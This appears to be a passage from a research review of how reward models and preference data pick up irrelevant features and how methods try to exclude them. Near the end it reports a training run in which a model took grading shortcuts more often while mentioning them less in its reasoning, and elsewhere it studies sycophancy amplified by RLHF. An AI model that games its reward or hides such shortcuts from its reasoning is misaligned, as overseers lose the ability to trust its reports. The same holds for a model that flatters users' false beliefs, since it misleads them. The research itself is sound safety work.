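Reviewers can also look for unwanted features before anyone trains a reward model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven collections of preference pairs. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had only 32 features, about four of which were active in any pair. A language model described each feature, and a second one checked the description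 against other pairs.

The researchers then estimated how each feature related to people's choices, using

P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γ × length difference),

where z is how strongly the feature distinguishes A from B. Including length meant that a feature could not look important merely because longer answers had more of it.

| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
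| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Predictions from these features averaged 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model whose reasons nobody could read. So a short list of readable features accounted for most of what was predictable about the choices, though far from all of it.

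Some annotators in the Community Alignment collection also wrote down their reasons. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests the method finds things people can recognise as reasons, but features that matched no explanation may be just as important for finding exclusions. The features also may not have caused the choices because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies what people like.

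A reviewer could easily misread the sustainability result in such a list as hostility to environmental concerns. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators' judgments were probably sound, but a reward model could learn from them to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. Rejecting the feature everywhere would also be wrong, because sustainability is relevant to some prompts.

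Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, who vote between chatbots' answers, often preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) and had no significant effect on its other abilities. The change corrected the annotators' judgments rather than excluding a feature, because whether an answer refuses a harmful request is clearly relevant to judging it.

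The method is limited where it matters most for the running example. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations of responses probably do not capture correctness. The autoencoder also cannot find a feature that never differs between the two responses, and ties have the same limit.

### Features that reach nobody's list

A reviewer can reject only the features that the dictionary contains. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, recount that one very large autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. They tested the consequences of such gaps by cutting the autoencoders for the professors-and-nurses task to an eighth of their width. This time they used gender labels to choose which features to remove, so human error could not affect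 the choice.

Accuracy on the worst group was 49% with the smaller dictionary and 76% with the full one. Retraining the classifier raised the 49% only to 57%, and its predictions still matched gender 69% of the time, because retraining could use the remaining gender information. The researchers then trained the small autoencoders further on text resembling five of the biographies. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 79%, and to 89% after the classifier was retrained. A developer can fill some gaps in a dictionary this way, but has to know which kind of text to train on.

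Irrelevant information can also be spread across many features with small effects. Suppose length affects a reward through fifty internal features that each contribute 0.02 to length's weight. The total is b = 1, as in the even split, but a reviewer who sees only features with large effects will see none of the fifty. Partly for this reason, Mu and Chen subtract every feature labelled as an artefact, however weak. That requires judging thousands of features, more than people can read. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes manual interpretation as infeasible at that scale and uses GPT-4o to write the labels.

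Other features on the list have no clear meaning. In the sparse-autoencoder study by Marks and colleagues, online workers found internal features easier to interpret than single neurons, but the autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations unexplained. A reviewer who keeps an obscure feature may preserve a bias, but rejecting it may discard evidence that the reviewer cannot put into words. The second risk is a real danger when the original judgments were tacit.

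### Plausible features

Reviewers may judge a feature by whether it looks sensible, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants favoured plausible reasons for their own choices. They will readily reject a feature that responds to semicolons, but they will probably keep one labelled "gives specific details" even if it also responds to length, which leaves length in the reward. Movva and colleagues warn, for example, that a model could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty from the aversion to uncertainty in HH-RLHF, which looks like a preference for helpful answers.

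Showing only the strongest examples makes this mistake more likely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A reviewer who saw only five passages about the *Titanic* would not know about the weaker responses. It would be safer to include weaker examples, and to edit the supposed feature in a few texts to see whether the model's output changes as the label implies. A fair test of the reviewers would use people who do not know which feature is spurious, which the SHIFT experiment did not do.

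### Interpretability in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how much of a model people can interpret. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that this difficulty came largely from weak tools and older designs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers could inspect many models without a sparse autoencoder.

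*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect set of features. A large connection can join features that never occur together, so it can appear to have a role that it does not have. SHIFT is less exposed to this problem than a method that reads the connections directly, because it estimates each feature's effect on real inputs.

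Complete accounts of how a model works have proven difficult to produce, and the large laboratories have changed their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from understanding networks fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Excluding a known bias requires finding only the features that carry it, but excluding everything irrelevant would require something much closer to a complete account of the model.

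Some newer tools might make a reviewer's job easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation, which would alert a reviewer to a possible bias. But a model can represent a user's gender without using it, so someone would still have to remove the information and see whether the answer changes.

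## Using a language model's sense of what is relevant

In the automated version of SHIFT, a language model judged which internal features were related to a person's profession. A more ambitious proposal is for developers to ask a language model to put into words what people take for granted about relevance. People who write about carrying coffee mention spills and ruined laptops, but they almost never write that the distance to a nearby fork doesn't matter, because every reader assumes it. A language model trained on enough of this writing may have learned these unstated assumptions. CROME already uses a language model in this way to list the attributes that should determine an answer's quality.

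The language model then resembles the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who guessed at other people's judgments from common ideas about what is plausible. Such ideas are probably a better guide to what should count than to what actually swayed someone, and choosing what to exclude depends on what should count.

### Turning an instruction into a mask

Much of this work is in robotics, where researchers often represent a robot's surroundings as a short list of labelled numbers. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) describes an early version, which reduces camera images to what matters for a task, given only a written description of the task.

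*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies the idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of preference pairs. A person guides a robot arm as it carries a mug past a table, a laptop and another person. With the same path, the person guiding the arm could intend it to avoid the laptop, stay near the other person or even move in curves. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" helps to show which they intended.

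The robot's state s consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the arm and the laptop. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of these numbers, then returns a mask m, where mⱼ = 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it is not. Training minimizes

error in fitting the demonstrations + λ × average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after a random amount between 0 and 1 has been added to number j. The reward r also depends on the instruction. The second term penalises any change in reward when an irrelevant number changes, much like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, except that a language model fills in the mask.

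If the language model masks accuracy by mistake in the accuracy-and-length example, pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately can still move the weight on accuracy away from zero. Deleting the masked input would prevent this correction. Hwang and colleagues also tried deletion, which did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best available movement and the one chosen using the learned reward. Regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than with a model that received the instruction but no mask. GPT-4o's masks therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that perfect masks gave.

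The quality of the masks depended on the instruction. Hwang and colleagues also tested vague commands, such as "Stay away", which names no object. A second language model, GPT-5, tried to complete these commands by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm had made a detour around the table, for example, GPT-5 could infer "Stay away from the table".

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
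|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o never masked anything that mattered. It erred only by masking too little, which is safer because the demonstrations can still correct it. However, a clear instruction names the relevant object, so GPT-4o mostly had to match the word "laptop" to the laptop's coordinates. That takes little tacit knowledge of what is relevant.

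### Indifference or inattention

A harder case arises when nobody mentions the feature. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may pass the laptop at widely varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter to them or because they were busy keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the ambiguity with a formula for the probability of a demonstrated movement:

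P(movement) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i over the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever θᵢ is.

Their system, published in May 2026, works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges each candidate feature and discards those it considers irrelevant to the task.
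2. The system measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, and compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to it.
3. The robot names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.
4. Training treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature.

The first step is necessary because the distance to an apple on the table also varies widely, so variation alone can't distinguish the apple, which nobody cares about, from the laptop, which the person neglected. In simulations with four relevant features and four distractors, the system did at least as well in every condition as one that asked about random features.

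Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm. Normalized reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature, and fell by 0.018 when it asked for demonstrations without giving an explanation. But the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the language model's filter. The gain also depended on the fourth step. Without it, reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature.

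### Setting the strength by vote

A filter that discards a feature outright leaves the person no way to bring it back. In October 2026 the same researchers published a softer version, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, combine with preference pairs. They ask GPT-5.2 ten separate times whether a typical human would consider a feature necessary for the task. If most of the answers are no, they set

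λₗ = cₗ × τ̃,

where cₗ is the share of answers calling feature l irrelevant. The quantity τ̃ is the median precision (one divided by the variance) of the robot's estimates for features the demonstrations taught well. Before asking the person anything, the robot assumes that the feature's weight is probably near zero, with a variance of 1/λₗ. In training terms this adds a penalty of ½λₗwₗ², which enough contrary answers from the person can overcome.

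Suppose τ̃ is 25. Ten votes out of ten give λ = 25, so the weight's standard deviation around zero is 0.20. Six votes give λ = 15 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Five votes are not a majority, so there is no exclusion. Whether there is a majority matters more than its size. Since all ten votes come from the same model, their agreement measures the model's consistency, and a model with a systematic error could be wrong all ten times.

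In simulations, the full method recovered 13.0% more reward than ordinary preference learning after five questions, averaged over 20 settings, and 30.8% more in the best case. The language model's votes account for only part of this gain, because the full method also discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features, and a version that only excluded irrelevant features beat the ordinary method by less. A study with 12 people also found large improvements, but the researchers gave the robot the correct division of features instead of the model's votes.

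The questions put to the language model were also fairly easy. The task description mentioned "a fragile ceramic coffee cup that is at risk of slipping" and a human right next to the table, while the distractors were objects like a fork and a marker. I expect most people would agree on the answers, so the questions are only a mild test of tacit knowledge.

### Checking the language model against data

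On ordinary tables of data, statistical methods often pick features better than a language model does. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, compared the two on six datasets. Standard statistical methods generally led to better predictions than Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that saw only the features' names and summary statistics. The names were still informative, since replacing them with meaningless labels lowered R², the share of variation explained, by about 0.20 on tasks that required predicting a number, and reduced performance slightly on classification tasks.

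The test data resembled the training data, so these results provide little evidence about whether a language model can identify features that will later stop being predictive, which is the main reason to consult one. The models tested were also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

How a developer asks the language model about relevance probably matters too. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) has the model sort features by relative relevance, since estimating an exact probability for each is harder. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) use data to set how much to trust the answers. If the language model gives feature j a relevance score vⱼ, training multiplies the penalty on that feature's weight by roughly vⱼ^(−α). The scores have no effect when α = 0, and when α = 1 a feature scored 0.1 is penalised ten times as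 heavily as one scored 1. The method combines models with different values of α according to how well they predict held-out examples, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is about as good as the best such combination.

This protects against nonsense, but it can't preserve a correct exclusion that the data don't support. Held-out data with the same spurious feature are no better for choosing α than for choosing the strength of a penalty. A developer who expects a distribution shift needs held-out data from after the shift, or has to trust the language model without this check.

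### Whether naming a feature changes what a model learns

All these systems convert the language model's words into a mask or a penalty. A simpler approach is to state the intended feature in the prompt and train as usual. In 2026, researchers tested this in an experiment on 37 features of text, ranging from capital letters to lying.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. The 37 features formed 663 usable pairs, and reversing which values went together in each pair gave 1,326 contests. They used both *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the whole model, and *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's activations without changing it.

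A single number for each feature, its strength s, predicted most of the results:

log-odds of following feature A over feature B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with features in place of answers. For pairs left out of the calculation, the stronger feature won 92.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. So when one of these weak features coincides with a difference in style, the model will usually learn the style.

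Naming the intended feature and telling the fine-tuned model to ignore everything else moved the model towards that feature in the large majority of cases. On a 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. The instruction is very broad because it covers features that nobody has named. The probes' results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage they read. The instruction therefore changed the model's answers but hardly changed how it represented the passage.

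Examples that separated the two features also helped. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, corrected the other missing combination in 69% of cases. This failed mainly when one feature was very much stronger than the other, and often for lying and other safety-related features.

The researchers report that AI agents carried out most of the experiment and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The lead researcher's biggest worry is how language models generated the passages.

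### A principle in words and a weight in practice

A language model can also state a principle and fail to apply it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 separately scored behaviours, of which the experiments used 89. Three other models then scored sets of responses on each behaviour and ranked the same responses by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers fitted a reward, a weighted sum of the scores, to these rankings.

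The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma 3 12B was given all of it, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings put a positive weight on sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma may not have favoured sycophantic responses as such. The scores for different behaviours may be correlated, and one behaviour can then pick up weight that belongs to another, as length can from accuracy. In either case, a policy trained on Gemma's reward would be pushed towards sycophancy.

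Because the behaviour was named and weighted, the researchers could see the problem and correct it. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and an equal one for "performative independence", which means shifting away from the user's view, to guard against a model learning to disagree by default. They then trained on the highest-scoring responses. After training, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text left out of training, though some dependence remained.

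Gaebler and colleagues also tried a more general safeguard, which requires every desirable behaviour to have a weight of at least zero and every undesirable one a weight of at most zero. The rankings then determine how much each behaviour matters, but not whether it counts as good or bad. In the accuracy-and-length example, a developer could declare length undesirable and require b ≤ 0. Training from a = b = 0 would otherwise increase both weights, but the constraint keeps b at zero while a rises to 2.

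A list of behaviours excludes some features by omission. One item measured whether a response treated people differently because of their gender, but no item recorded which gender benefited. When the researchers corrupted the preferences to favour stereotyped job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed much of the bias to the policy, while the weighted sum passed on little.

Leaving a behaviour off the list keeps it from earning reward directly, but the policy can still change it. Gaebler and colleagues warn that an omitted behaviour remains outside direct control and may become a proxy for something on the list. In their experiments, they selected among ready-made responses, which is less likely to exploit such gaps than full reinforcement learning.

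### Typical people and missing candidates

The Gemma result suggests that the worry about CROME applies here too, since a language model can share the bias it is supposed to exclude. Asking a different language model may help, since the three models' weights on sycophancy differed, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

People also disagree about what is relevant. Merker and colleagues ask the language model about a "typical human" and tell it to answer no when it is unclear whether a feature matters. That default suits forks and markers, but it excludes unusual preferences, such as those of someone with a burnt hand, who may care which side the mug arrives on. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) addresses this by looking for changes in a person's demonstrations that the instruction doesn't explain. The system estimates the preference behind those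 changes, then asks the language model what is relevant for that person.

Both of Merker's systems also need a list of candidate features for the language model to judge. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) has the language model write the list. The method proposes features that might explain a demonstration, fits weights to them, and proposes more if something is still unexplained. This could help an annotator who would recognise a feature but never think of it. It can't produce a feature that the language model also has no words for, such as an unnoticed pixel pattern. Masked IRL partly avoids the problem because its mask covers all 19 numbers in the robot's state, so whatever the language model doesn't mark as relevant is excluded. A chatbot's answer has no comparable list of parts, since the same words determine both its accuracy and its length.

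## Whether the methods hold up in reward models

Reward models are a harder case than classifiers because developers train policies to score highly on them. A classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature makes mistakes only where that feature is misleading. Training a policy makes its answers show more of any irrelevant feature that still earns reward, as the length example showed. A reward model can therefore ignore an excluded feature in test-set answers but still reward it in the answers the policy learns to write.

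### How training enlarges a small bias

Developers usually train the policy to score high while staying close to the model they started from. If training works perfectly, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β),

where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the policy stays near its starting point. A smaller β means more pressure to score high.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain why language models often become more sycophantic after training on human feedback. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. If 73% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user, agreement earns one extra point of reward. The trained policy then agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.25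 it agrees 96% of the time, even though 27% of annotators preferred the correction.

In general, the share of answers with a feature g changes by

(covariance of g and exp(r / β)) / (average of exp(r / β)),

where both quantities refer to the starting model's answers. So a feature becomes more common when answers that have it tend to score higher, even if the feature earns no reward itself. If b = 0 but accurate answers tend to be longer, the policy's answers will still get longer. That is harmless, but it means that a policy's length can't show by itself whether the reward model favours length.

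Under strong optimization pressure, the highest scores matter most, so a few answers that agree with the user and score exceptionally well can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the extra points to the annotators. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them over corrections is positive. Lopsided comparisons weigh heavily in that average. If agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average is −0.11 and corrections score higher on average.

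The researchers looked for this bias in public reward models, using factual questions on which a user pushes a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those prompts but less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

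Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level (one point in the example above). They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any rise in sycophancy. They haven't tested it by training a policy. The correction also needs a program that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Users often only imply their beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

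Changing who judges the answers might also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, since people may favour answers that match their own misconceptions. A developer could test this by having other annotators compare the same answers.

### Biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four recent ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench2. They tested length with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (about 171) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

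None of the five models ignored length. At ordinary lengths the older model did no better than chance, but it often picked the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several of the newer models did the opposite, scoring padded correct answers below shorter wrong ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. In terms of the accuracy-and-length example, they wanted b = 0 but got a negative b.

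The size and direction of the bias also depend on the text. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that overshot, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench2 (rank correlation 0.27), but this may be because longer answers there are better.

### Removing a direction

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues look for a single direction in the reward model's activations that corresponds to it. Let h be the list of activations from which the model computes its score. They average h over answers that have the feature, subtract the average over answers that lack it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p, which they call a probe. They then replace h with

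h − α (p·h) p,

where α is normally 1, so that nothing along p remains. If the score is a weighted sum u·h, it becomes

u·h − α (u·p)(p·h).

When the direction for accuracy is at right angles to p, this sets b to 0 and leaves a unchanged. When the two directions overlap, the model also loses some of its ability to reward accuracy. The method needs no retraining and only a modest number of examples, but someone has to name the feature and write the examples.

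| Feature | Bias before removal | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Present in all five models, in differing directions | Gap between padded and short answers shrank |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounded unsure | Bias shrank in all five |
| Position among options | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position | Variation shrank in three |
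| Agreement with the user | Models agreed with 24% to 63% of wrong suggestions | Wrong agreement fell only at the expense of right agreement or other abilities |
| Style of a particular language model | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average | Too entangled with content for a simple fix |

The test of uncertainty put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. After the correction removed the direction for hedging, they preferred direct answers to questions they could answer and hedged answers to questions they got wrong, so they could still use their own uncertainty.

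A related test shows the risk of removing too much. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward models preferred high confidence mainly when they were right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole component along the chosen directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing half of it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10. In that model, stated confidence carried useful information, and only part of its effect on the score was bias.

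The reward models showed a milder version of the position effect from the stockings experiment. The older model strongly favoured the last option, and each of the newer ones consistently favoured at least one position. Nobody had previously studied this bias in reward models, according to Fein and colleagues, although researchers knew it well in language models that answer questions.

The method did not work well on sycophancy. The researchers used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so following a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but followed a wrong suggestion 58% of the time. No single direction separated agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, and consistency training had the same problem.

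To measure style, they calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, compared with the other nine. Every reward model's scores correlated with some of these likelihoods, in individual cases by 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A reward model can thus give a response a higher score for sounding like Qwen, which an annotator would be unlikely to think of as a reason to prefer it.

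### Whether removal survives optimization

Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues accept any loss clearly below five points. That threshold is generous, because about five points separated the top five models in the ranking.

They also tested the length correction with best-of-N, choosing from 64 answers to each question. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But for AlpacaEval they built new probes from similar requests instead of reusing the mathematics probe. A probe for length may therefore need examples from the kind of text the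 policy will train on.

It is important to compare answers to the same question because those answers compete during training. Suppose people ask for recipes and for dates of events. Recipes are long and get high scores, and dates are short and get low scores, but longer answers don't score higher within either kind of question. Score and length are still correlated across all questions. A correction that removes this overall correlation will subtract points for length everywhere, and the policy will learn to write recipes that are too short.

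*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when it retested a published length correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues. The correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four newer reward models now penalized length, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalized it before. On mathematics, all five reward models ended up rewarding length. Best-of-N choices got worse on AlpacaEval for two reward models and better for two others, and in one case accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

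### Replacing one bias with another

Excluding length successfully can still do harm if it pushes the policy towards another irrelevant feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and a charge for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

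A token is a word or part of a word. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

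The likely explanation is that hedges take up words, so a policy that has to save words drops them, and reward models tend to score the result as confident. The loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence and harder to explain. The penalty had a fixed size that was not based on how much Skywork-Llama-8B favoured length, and this is one of the models that already penalized padding in mathematics. Some of the damage may therefore come from a correction that was too strong for this reward model.

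Penalizing length could also encourage flattery, because flattering responses can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, penalizing length did not encourage flattery in their training experiment.

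### Why a fixed test set cannot show the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of removing a bias by whether the policy's true reward rises and whether other spurious features change. The accuracy-and-length example can show the main outcomes. Suppose the true reward is accuracy alone, a reward model uses accuracy + length (so a = b = 1), and a developer removes length completely. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the accuracy, length and confidence of the starting model's answers are jointly normal, each with variance 1. Rewarding length then shifts the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with length, and removing length from the reward undoes the shift.

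| Length's correlation with accuracy | Length's correlation with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Each change is the difference between a policy trained before the correction and one trained after it. A correction that changed neither accuracy nor confidence would be a *silent non-op*. Substitution also includes cases where another spurious feature changes while the true reward stays the same. A further label covers corrections whose outcome depends on which test set the developer used to estimate the bias.

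All four rows have the same reward model and the same correction, and differ only in the developer's starting model. A fixed test set contains the same answers in every case, so any score computed from it is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a similar set of four starting models. Their impossibility result covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such measures, and it holds even if the test set records the true reward of every answer. The RewardBench results for CROME, RRM and PRISM therefore can't show whether those methods removed a bias or moved it.

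Test sets that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of a reward model's scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the sycophancy example, doubling the scores would raise agreement from 54% to 76%. Corrections often change the scale, so a developer needs to measure it before and after.

### What would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by optimizing a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing the two policies on true reward and on the average level of every other spurious feature. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough in practice. They recommend using at least two starting models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

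The proof applies only if the developer has a list of the spurious features and can measure each one, which is a demanding condition. The researchers say that passing such a check rules out substitution only among the features on the list. Their method also compares averages, so it can miss a change that makes some answers longer and others shorter. The proof doesn't help find where the pressure went when nobody can name the features.

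Few developers do even the part that is possible. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. One of those two was the probe method, which still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another twelve works reported that the policy improved but did not track the other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None measured the trained policy's confidence, although some of the damage from the length penalty was to that confidence.

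### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case in which training pressure moved from a visible behaviour to a hidden one. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning reward without doing the task properly, such as by exploiting a flaw in how a program grades the work.

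According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions accurately reflect how often the model took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

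The penalty was supposed to exclude shortcuts, but it was most effective at discouraging the model from writing about them. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Still, this kind of substitution is particularly worrying because developers read the reasoning to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts. Google gives it as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

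### Which exclusions carry over

The evidence is strongest for a simple feature with a name, such as length. Removing the direction for length improved best-of-N choices on two kinds of text, although nobody has reported the same for a full training run. For hedging and position, the evidence comes mostly from fixed test sets. CROME and RRM went further by training policies and measuring length and win rates, but those figures don't show whether confidence or sycophancy changed. The tie-training experiments tested choices between given options, so they don't show what a policy would do when generating text of its own.

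The methods carry over less well to reward models when what should be ignored depends on context. Agreement with a user is the clearest example, because a single direction, a fixed penalty and a blanket instruction all treat correct and incorrect agreement alike. Marking individual cases, as Ghosal and colleagues did for traffic, seems more promising, but it is untested against a policy that learns to exploit mistakes in the marks.

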